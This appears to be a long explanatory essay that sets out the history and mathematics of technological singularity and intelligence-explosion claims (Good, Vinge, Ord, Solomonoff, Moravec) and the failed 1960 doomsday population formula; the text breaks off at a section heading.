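# Technological singularity scenarios: the growth models behind them and the case against their extrapolations

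## What singularity claims say and where they came from

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which accelerating technological change would make human affairs discontinuous with the past. Most versions of the idea rest on a feedback loop, in which some product of progress, such as a larger population or a better computer, makes further progress faster. Whether progress then keeps accelerating, settles into steady growth or fades depends on how strong the loop is and on what counteracts it. People have argued about this since the middle of the twentieth century, including mathematicians, computer scientists, economists and philosophers.

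### The origin of the idea

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, an obituary in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and tastes, with no mention of intelligent machines. The wording is Ulam's, and he may not have weighed it much. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) explained that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

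*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. It dates the first form of the intelligence explosion argument to 1959, in the work of the statistician I. J. Good. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) later described how the explosion might happen. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they build one with that of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They educate this machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

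The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out as premises and conclusions, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
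4. Each better machine could in turn design one better than itself.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step for the reader to fill in. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled it out and added the condition that each machine must actually do what it is capable of doing. He then rebuilt the argument with time limits, claiming that there will be human-level AI within centuries. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow within decades of that. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination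 and active prevention. He also assumes, for simplicity, that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, which some critics deny.

Good's premises, even if all true, do not imply an "explosion". They establish that each machine is better than the last, but not how much better or how long each redesign takes. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the machines can improve forever without passing a fixed limit. For example, gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on never total more than 20. If each redesign takes a decade of laboratory work, the improvement may be endless but slow. Most of the later mathematics is an attempt to specify these two quantities.

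The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge joined Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. He first used "singularity" in this sense in a 1983 opinion piece, according to Chalmers, but the text that spread the idea was a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. There Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, claimed that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

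- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making promises for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

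Vinge drew those dates largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he acknowledged that comparisons with the brain were uncertain. He describes a 1992 workshop where a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Most thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines might be ten orders of magnitude short and the singularity might never come. Vinge wrote that, if so, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design.

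The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which relies much more on long historical trends than on Good's loop.

### Nine meanings of one word

By this time "singularity" meant too many things. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature:

- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
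- **Self-improving technology:** better technology speeds up the development of better technology.
- **Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves, as in Good's argument.
- **Emergence of superintelligence:** minds smarter than human ones come into being, at whatever speed.
- **Prediction horizon:** beyond some point people cannot foresee anything useful.
- **Phase transition:** life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when artificial minds succeed humanity.
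- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes.
- **Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when speeding up turns into slowing down.
- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date. Few people, if any, find this plausible, Sandberg notes.

The main groups of singularity claims are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. They are roughly associated with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively. Writers often switch between them, and Vinge's own essay uses several at once, but a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

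Ulam's sentence describes only acceleration. Vinge noticed this and objected that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

Superintelligence does not require accelerating progress. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Suppose that people range from 100 to 105 on some scale, and that machines start at zero and gain one point a year. For most of a century, the machines seem far less intelligent than people. Then they cross the entire human range in five years and keep improving. This feels like an explosion to anyone watching, even though the machines improved at a constant rate, without feedback.

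Prediction can fail even without intelligent machines. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price of a product step by step. For some supply and demand curves, prices become chaotic, so a tiny error about today's market grows exponentially and ruins any long-range forecast. Conversely, a contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argued that people might still predict some of the behaviour of posthuman minds, even if those minds were to us as we are to ants. Simpler creatures survive among humans by tracking only the human behaviour that matters to them.

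Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and faster without thinking any better, and he treats the two as logically independent. Vinge had made a similar point when he doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would produce any human insight.

The distinctions matter because evidence for one claim often has no bearing on another. A chart of accelerating inventions since the Stone Age describes a process already under way. Sandberg doubts that such data can count for or against an intelligence explosion, which would begin only once machines can do the research. A lot of popular writing about the singularity doesn't name the quantity that is supposed to accelerate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) says that a singularity hypothesis has to name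 a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history.

### Growth rates, feedback and the shapes of curves

"Accelerating" is ambiguous because growth can be relative or absolute. A growth rate usually means relative growth, the percentage by which something increases in a given time. By that measure, a rise from 1 to 2 and a rise from 2 to 4 are equal. Absolute growth is the difference between the two values, so the second rise is twice the first. A higher percentage rate means a shorter doubling time.

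Positive feedback occurs when an increase in something causes further increase, as when savings earn interest on earlier interest. Negative feedback occurs when an increase limits further increase, as when a herd grows, eats its pasture bare and stops growing. If positive feedback is proportional, so that twice as much produces twice as much growth, the result is exponential growth, with a constant percentage rate and doubling time. This does not produce a singularity. The percentage rate rises only if returns are better than proportional. Sandberg finds that super-exponential growth then appears in many models, and that even small increasing returns can be enough to produce it.

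In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows at a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The table shows three hypothetical quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Super-exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 10 |
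|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 3.6 |
| 30 | 8 | – | 5.6 |
| 60 | 64 | – | 9.4 |

A quantity that grows exponentially, doubling every ten years, becomes enormous but is finite at every date. A super-exponential quantity might take ten years to double the first time, five the second and two and a half the third. If each doubling continues to take half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twenty years, and the formula gives no finite value at the twenty-year mark. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity. Some super-exponential curves, whose doubling times shrink more slowly, never reach one. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the speed explosion, the doubling time also halves at each step. Computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, and the whole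 series ends in four years.

The S-curve column shows why extrapolation is difficult, since even accurate data from the early part of a curve can give very little indication of where it ends up. In year 15 the S-curve is at 2.7 and the exponential at 2.8, a difference within ordinary measurement error, and the S-curve's midpoint is still about twelve years away. By year 60 the two differ nearly sevenfold.

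Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Neither would look like an explosion to people who expect one within months, so most authors who model an intelligence explosion assume faster-than-exponential growth.

### Scenarios, forecasts and three objections

A scenario describes what would follow if certain inputs fed back on one another in a certain way. A forecast drops the condition and gives a date or a probability. Good's argument is a scenario and his date of 1978 was a forecast, so either can fail without the other. The predicted dates of 1978, the end of the century, and 2021, which Yudkowsky proposed in an article he later marked obsolete, have all passed. The missed dates don't refute the feedback argument, but they do count against reading dates off hardware trends.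 Chalmers had criticised that practice because he thought finding the right algorithms was the harder problem.

A scenario with no date attached has the opposite weakness, since no event can prove it wrong, but readers can still check whether its assumptions hold. Sandberg values the models mainly because they make the assumptions explicit and show how the outcome shifts when one of them changes. He treats the infinities in these models as physicists treat those in the equations of gravity, as signs of where the theory stops applying. An infinite value in a growth model suggests that some factor left out of the equations will take over before the predicted date. The model may still be informative about the years before then, so the fact that nothing real can be infinite is not enough reason to dismiss it.

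The factors left out are where the serious objections lie, and they fall under three heads.

Saturation is the claim that the growing quantity has a ceiling. Good considered this objection to his own argument in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might get no further than translating languages and writing uninspired music. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. The number of useful facts about nature may also be limited, in which case knowledge would follow an S-curve however clever the discoverers became.

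Limiting feedbacks can slow growth even when it is far from any ceiling. Progress may make the next step harder, or it may depend on an input that doesn't speed up. Thorstad cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars yielded more than forty newly approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, an editor similarly suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

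Social friction is anything people and institutions do to slow a technology down, from adopting it late to banning it. Chalmers listed disinclination and prevention among his defeaters and left open how likely they were. Vinge thought both were close to hopeless. He argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of each advance in automation were so compelling that outlawing it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge gave very little evidence for this empirical claim about how rivals behave.

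## Which feedback equations reach infinity, and which do not

Good's argument left open how much each improvement adds and how long it takes to arrive. The simplest models merge the two into a single speed of improvement, which depends on the level already reached. Let A stand for that level, whether of a society's technology or of an AI system's ability. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and p sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. With p = 0 there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. With p = 1 doubling A doubles the speed, as with compound interest, and with p = 2 it quadruples the speed.

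### Below, at and above an exponent of 1

Suppose A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10% a year, so that k = 0.1.

If p is between 0 and 1, A rises forever but its percentage growth rate falls. For p = 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/20)², with t in years. A reaches 4 at year 20, when it is growing at only 5% a year.

If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at 10% and A grows exponentially as e^(0.1t), reaching 7.4 at year 20.

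If p is above 1, the solution is

A = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(p−1)), with T = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

where A₀ is the starting level. This is hyperbolic growth, and T is the date of its singularity. For p = 1.5 the formula gives T = 20 and A = 1/(1 − t/20)². A is 4 at year 10, 16 at year 15 and 400 at year 19, and at year 20 the formula has no finite value. The first doubling takes 5.9 years and the next 4.1, and every later one takes about 71% as long as the one before. Doubling times that shrink by a constant factor always add up to a finite total, and they do so for every p above 1.

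An exponent closer to 1 only postpones the singularity. With p = 1.1 it comes at year 100, and with p = 1.01 at year 1,000. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the singularity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1 but disappears only when the exponent reaches 1. This makes the equation awkward to use with real data. At year 20 the p = 1.1 curve stands at 9.3 and the exponential at 7.4. Rough measurements could easily fail to distinguish the two, even though only the p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity in finite time.

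Sandberg reports an argument by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that a plausible model of knowledge must avoid infinite knowledge at any future date and zero knowledge at any past one. Exponents above 1 fail the first requirement, and exponents below 1 fail the second. For example, when the p = 0.5 curve is run backwards, A reaches zero twenty years before the start. Only an exponent of 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both requirements. Sandberg replies that nobody should expect such an abstract model to hold for all of time, and this seems right.

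### A test for any feedback equation

A power of A is a convenient way to describe feedback, but feedback need not take that form. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines how A behaves when dA/dt = f(A), for any function f.

The answer comes from adding up times. When A is at some level, it rises at speed f(A), so a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Add these up over every level from the start to infinity and the total is

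T = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A passes every level before the date T, and there is a singularity. If the integral is infinite, A may still pass every level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition. He adds that f must stay above zero throughout, since otherwise A would get stuck.

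For f = 0.1A^1.5, the integral from 1 to infinity is 20, which is the date found above. For f = 0.1A, the time needed to reach level A is 10 log A (with natural logarithms throughout), which grows without limit as A increases. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) presents this test under its mathematical name, the Osgood condition. It also proves that a power law with p at or below 1 stays finite even if the pace k changes over time, as long as k stays bounded.

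The test turns up a kind of growth that the power law cannot produce. Take

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), called doubly exponential growth because the exponent is itself exponential. The time needed to reach level A grows as log log A, extremely slowly but without limit. Each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but these times have no finite sum, so A stays finite at every date.

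The table compares doubly exponential growth with the power laws. Every column starts at 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year. The doubly exponential column uses Moravec's version, which replaces log A with 1 + log A, because log 1 is zero and A would otherwise never grow.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | 0.1A(1 + log A) (doubly exponential) | p = 1.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
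| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 33 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 295 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | 595 | no finite value |
| 30 | 6.3 | 20 | 194 million | – |

The doubly exponential curve is ahead of the hyperbolic one for more than eighteen of the twenty years. An observer comparing the two in year 15 would probably guess wrong about which was about to become infinite. Ord concludes that whether a singularity occurs depends on how f behaves at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither establish one nor rule it out. They are evidence only when combined with an assumption about the shape of f.

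Moravec used algebra software to explore the border between exponential and singular growth. Squaring the whole factor 1 + log A brings back the singularity, at year 10 in the example above. Multiplying the unsquared factor by a doubly nested logarithm instead gives a triple exponential, which grows faster than the curve from 1 + log A alone but has no singularity. A further nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, and so on, so there is an endless family of equations without a singularity whose growth rates lie between A and every power of A with an exponent above 1.

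Ord thinks A log A could describe something real. If A is the number of AI researchers working on AI, and each contributes in proportion to log A because colleagues' results spill over weakly, their combined effect is A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form too. But any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push the process out of this narrow range, and Ord says he would regard the whole thing as a footnote if smooth equations were all there was to consider.

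A quantity can also stay small until just before it becomes infinite. The rule dA/dt = e^A has very strong feedback and satisfies the blow-up condition. If A is zero one year before the singularity, it is 2.5 a month before, 5.9 a day before, 9.1 an hour before and about 17 one second before.

### When improvement comes in rounds

All these equations assume that an improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, engineers have to design, manufacture and install a better chip before it can help anyone design its successor. Ord calls the time each round of this feedback loop takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, each round takes about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to cross the gap. Delays that short rarely matter, but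 a round of AI development can take months or years.

Write Aₙ for the level after n rounds. The equation becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every round takes the same time, no singularity is possible, however steep f is. Only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same is true if rounds vary in length, provided they never get shorter than some fixed minimum above zero.

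In the p = 1.5 example with yearly steps, A is 3.4 at year 10, 34 at year 19 and 53 at year 20, when the smooth equation has no finite value. It then climbs to about 5,900 at year 25 and 130 million at year 28. With rounds of fixed length, a power above 1 always produces this roughly doubly exponential growth.

Compounding in fixed rounds instead of continuously slows ordinary exponential growth only slightly. Ten per cent compounded once a year for twenty years gives 6.7, against 7.4 with continuous compounding. Hyperbolic growth reaches only 53 in fixed rounds but infinity with continuous compounding, because the smooth curve relies on compounding infinitely often in the final stretch. Adding a lag to a smooth equation has the same effect as fixed rounds. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that any fixed delay prevents the blow-up in one such model.

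Making each round a year long removes the singularity but delays a four-hundredfold increase by only four years. The smooth curve passes 400 at year 19, and the stepped curve passes it in year 23.

To see what would bring the singularity back, Ord lets the generation time change from one round to the next. Call the length of round n Tₙ and the gain from it ΔAₙ. His theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

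- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

He calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition and the requirement on times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite interval. The proof is that without the Zeno condition, only finitely many rounds finish by any date, and without boundlessness, even infinitely many rounds leave A below some fixed level. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

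Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, which leads to strange results. Ord compares two loops. In the first, round n lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A. The second loop has a singularity because its times add up to about 100.6, while the first has none because its times have no finite sum.

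Example numbers for the two loops show how little one can infer about speed from the word "singularity". If the unit of time is a year and the first loop starts at 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with more than 600 digits, all in just over two years. The second loop takes a century to reach infinity, and a year before then it has added about 461. By that point it has had to complete around 10^200 rounds, which no physical process could do.

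The theorem also distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which people tend to quote. Doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves. In the yearly example, A grows about 110-fold between years 27 and 28, so its average doubling time that year is under two months, and it keeps falling towards zero. There is still no singularity, because each round takes a year.

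Ord concludes that growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is the default, although the power law had made it look like a rare exception. The mathematics is hard to dispute. Applying it to AI means treating progress as a series of rounds with a minimum length, and Ord concedes that some feedback loops have no distinct generations. Many small improvements may overlap and feed into each other at different speeds. But each would still take some time to make and put to use, and the argument requires only a minimum delay.

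### Computers that speed up their own improvement

The standard example of shrinking rounds goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He considered what would happen to Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power for a given price, once computers could do the work of computer scientists. In Ord's simplified version, the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, adding up to four years, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. The total time is finite and the speed doubles in every round, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

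The schedule looks less plausible at later doublings. The tenth, which brings speed to about a thousand times its starting level, has to happen in a day and a half, and the twentieth in two minutes. If each doubling needs new chips, a factory has to make and install them in that time. Ord also notes that Moore's law has needed ever more labour and capital to keep going, and that computing has ultimate physical limits.

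Solomonoff's own model is more careful than the series. He let c be the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Spending on AI at a rate R adds to the community, and it adds more as computing gets cheaper. Computing power per dollar in turn improves in proportion to c, at a rate that would double it every four years if c stayed at 1. Combining the two relations gives

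dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, with a = 0.1733

The squared term on the right makes this equation similar to the power law with p = 2, and it reaches infinity for any positive R. With R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, Solomonoff put the infinity at 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending, it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth, after 21.5 years. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

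He did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinite values usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he identified the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. That had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted to relying on faith in past performance for the ones not yet discovered. He did predict growth of at least a hundredfold for the 11-year case. That forecast needs the model to hold almost until the infinity, because in his equation c reaches 10 about fourteen months before it but 100 only six weeks before it.

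*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models the world's stock of useful knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V. It assumes that each unit added to W multiplies V by the same factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed, V reaches infinity in a finite time, which is the singularity.

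Moravec then decided that the assumption was too generous, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. The assumption treats discoveries as independent, so that the benefits of a better algorithm and a better circuit always multiply. He tried weaker links between knowledge and computing speed. Growth is exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but the singularity returns if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec reasoned that it might be the square because the speed of each computer and the number of computers could both grow in proportion to knowledge.

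In Ord's terms, Moravec's refinement is that successive generations of computers don't have to double in speed. If generation n is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, the rounds take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If generation n is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and the total grows without limit. The exact threshold lies between the two, at the same nested logarithms that Moravec found for the smooth equations. Hardware therefore doesn't have to improve exponentially, but the rounds must still shrink towards zero.

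### What modellers mean by an infinity

Other modellers share Sandberg's view that an infinity marks the point where a model stops applying. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the quantity will really become infinite. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Li and colleagues report that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) interpret infinities the same way. Solomonoff also held this view.

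The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, recalls the early model of the atom in which electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, where their distance from it would be zero and the attraction infinite. Nobody concluded that atoms were singularities, and quantum theory eventually replaced the model. Hut thinks technological singularities should likewise be treated as signs that a model is flawed.

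Hut's own example from technology is Moore's law, an exponential, which doesn't reach infinity at any date. He objects there to extending a trend beyond the range where it holds, which is a fair objection for a curve of any shape. For curves that do have a singularity, the important question is how far A gets before the model fails, and that can't be determined from the equation. In the p = 1.5 example, A has grown fourfold by year 10, so if the model fails then, the infinity was irrelevant. By year 19 A has grown 400-fold, and a model that holds until then has been right about nearly everything anyone would care about.

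Sometimes a quantity reaches infinity only because of the units chosen to measure progress. Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine years and infinite after ten. This growth is exactly hyperbolic, but the machine has only become fully reliable at a fixed set of tasks. Ord uses a similar example and compares it with the event horizon of a black hole, where physicists took decades to work out that an apparent singularity came from their choice of coordinates.

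The choice of scale affects other descriptions of growth even more. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same record is exponential in the odds of winning. A claim that AI ability grows faster than exponentially can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it. A singularity depends less on the scale, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. It disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as percentage reliability.

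### Ord's phases

The infinity may mark the point where something else takes over. Ord considers two limits that could do so, a minimum generation time and a maximum value of A.

Ord thinks a floor on the length of feedback loops is particularly likely. Some loops in AI development are very short; a system can rewrite its scaffold, the software tools around it, in seconds. But this changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and the improvements would probably run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI might shorten all of these loops a great deal, but Ord expects each to have some minimum length.

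When the rounds stop getting shorter, the pattern of growth depends on what each one adds. A fixed amount per round gives a straight line, and a fixed percentage gives an exponential. Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible, and on that assumption an intelligence explosion would pass through four phases:

1. A human-speed exponential, while people do all the research.
2. An acceleration, as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds shorten. The percentage growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
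3. A machine-speed exponential, once the research is fully automated and the rounds are as short as they can get.
4. A plateau, as A approaches its ceiling.

As a hypothetical example, suppose A starts at 1, every round raises it by 10%, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. If rounds can become arbitrarily short, their times add up to ten years, and A reaches infinity at year 10. Now suppose that no round can take less than about a week. The rounds reach that limit after 9.8 years, when A is 37. A is 88 at year 10 and then grows 142-fold a year, reaching about 12,500 at year 11. At the original human pace of one round a year, it would have reached 2.9 by then.

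An observer in year 9 would find that the singular curve fits well and would be wrong about what came next, though they would be right to expect something dramatic.

An intelligence explosion may plateau before it reaches the limits of what intelligence can do. The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may use computing power poorly compared with some other design. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, or the starting system may have a flaw that stalls the process early. Ord points out that people who assume an explosion would end in near omniscience overlook these possibilities.

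The phases are a sketch, and Ord has no data on the length of each round or the gain per round. If the gain per round shrinks as ideas get harder to find, the third phase would be slower than exponential. If the ceiling is low, A could level off before its growth has accelerated much.

### Fast without being singular

A rising growth rate does not always lead to a singularity, though someone used to the power law would infer one. Suppose that some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, Ord notes, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. It is also more than a thousand times its starting level after one year and about three trillion times after two.

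Faster research could cause trouble even if growth keeps its original form and there is no singularity. Ord imagines that AI makes research run ten times as fast, so that each year brings a decade's worth of progress at the old human pace. A company three months behind its rival would then be behind by what used to be two and a half years of work, which makes it more likely that one developer ends up far ahead of everyone else. Each new system would be a larger jump from the last, so society would have fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. Safety research, company decisions and public understanding might not speed up to match.

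Solomonoff had a similar worry in 1985 about a scientific community a hundred times the size of the existing one. He listed what the previous hundred years had brought, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers. Any one of these might take a person years to understand, and he asked his readers to imagine the whole list arriving in a single year.

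## Population and world output: the hyperbola that broke

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation in *Science* that predicted the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day, according to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026). The equation matters because it tracked world population well for three decades after publication and because economists later found a believable mechanism behind it. It is also one of the few singularity forecasts that anyone can check against good data.

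### The 1960 equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which gives an S-curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. People differ, they argued, because they communicate and can join forces until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then live better and grow faster. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises as a power of the population N:

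dN/dt = aN × N^(1/k)

This is the previous section's power law with exponent p = 1 + 1/k. For any positive k, it has a singularity at some date T, and the population follows N = K/(T − t)^k.

To find T, K and k, they gathered 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out figures that seemed merely to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

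with t in calendar years. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of this curve. Because k is so close to 1, p is almost exactly 2, and the growth rate is very nearly proportional to the population itself. The percentage growth rate is then about 100 divided by the number of years left, and the next doubling takes about half the time left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the formula gave growth of 1.5% a year and a doubling in 34 years. By 2016 the population would have been doubling every five years, and by the end of 2025 every six months, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

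The 0.87 in the formula corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. The forecast was for a singularity between 2021 and 2032.

The authors didn't expect an infinite number of people either. For fun, they ran the curve backwards, which put the first human 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, *Time* magazine took the paper as a dramatic way of showing that runaway growth must end in catastrophe. The authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children, perhaps through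 taxes on larger families.

### How long the formula worked

The table compares the formula, evaluated at the start of each year, with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | – |

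The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). The forecast took longer to fail than Dorn expected. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

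The growth rate had left the curve much earlier. It peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), while the doomsday formula gave only 1.55% for that year and did not reach 2.3% until late 1983. After 1963 the actual rate fell while the formula's rose. The two crossed in the mid-1970s at a little under 2%, but the earlier rapid growth kept the population itself above the curve for almost another twenty years. This lag probably explains why Sandberg dates the misfit from 1970, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993, thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

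Most of the articles that marked the date say the prediction failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children, as Cohen told Gibbs. Kosmo reports current projections that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where researchers debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse. The 1960 paper is poor evidence on that question, because nobody has shown that it influenced how many children people had.

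### Kremer's mechanism

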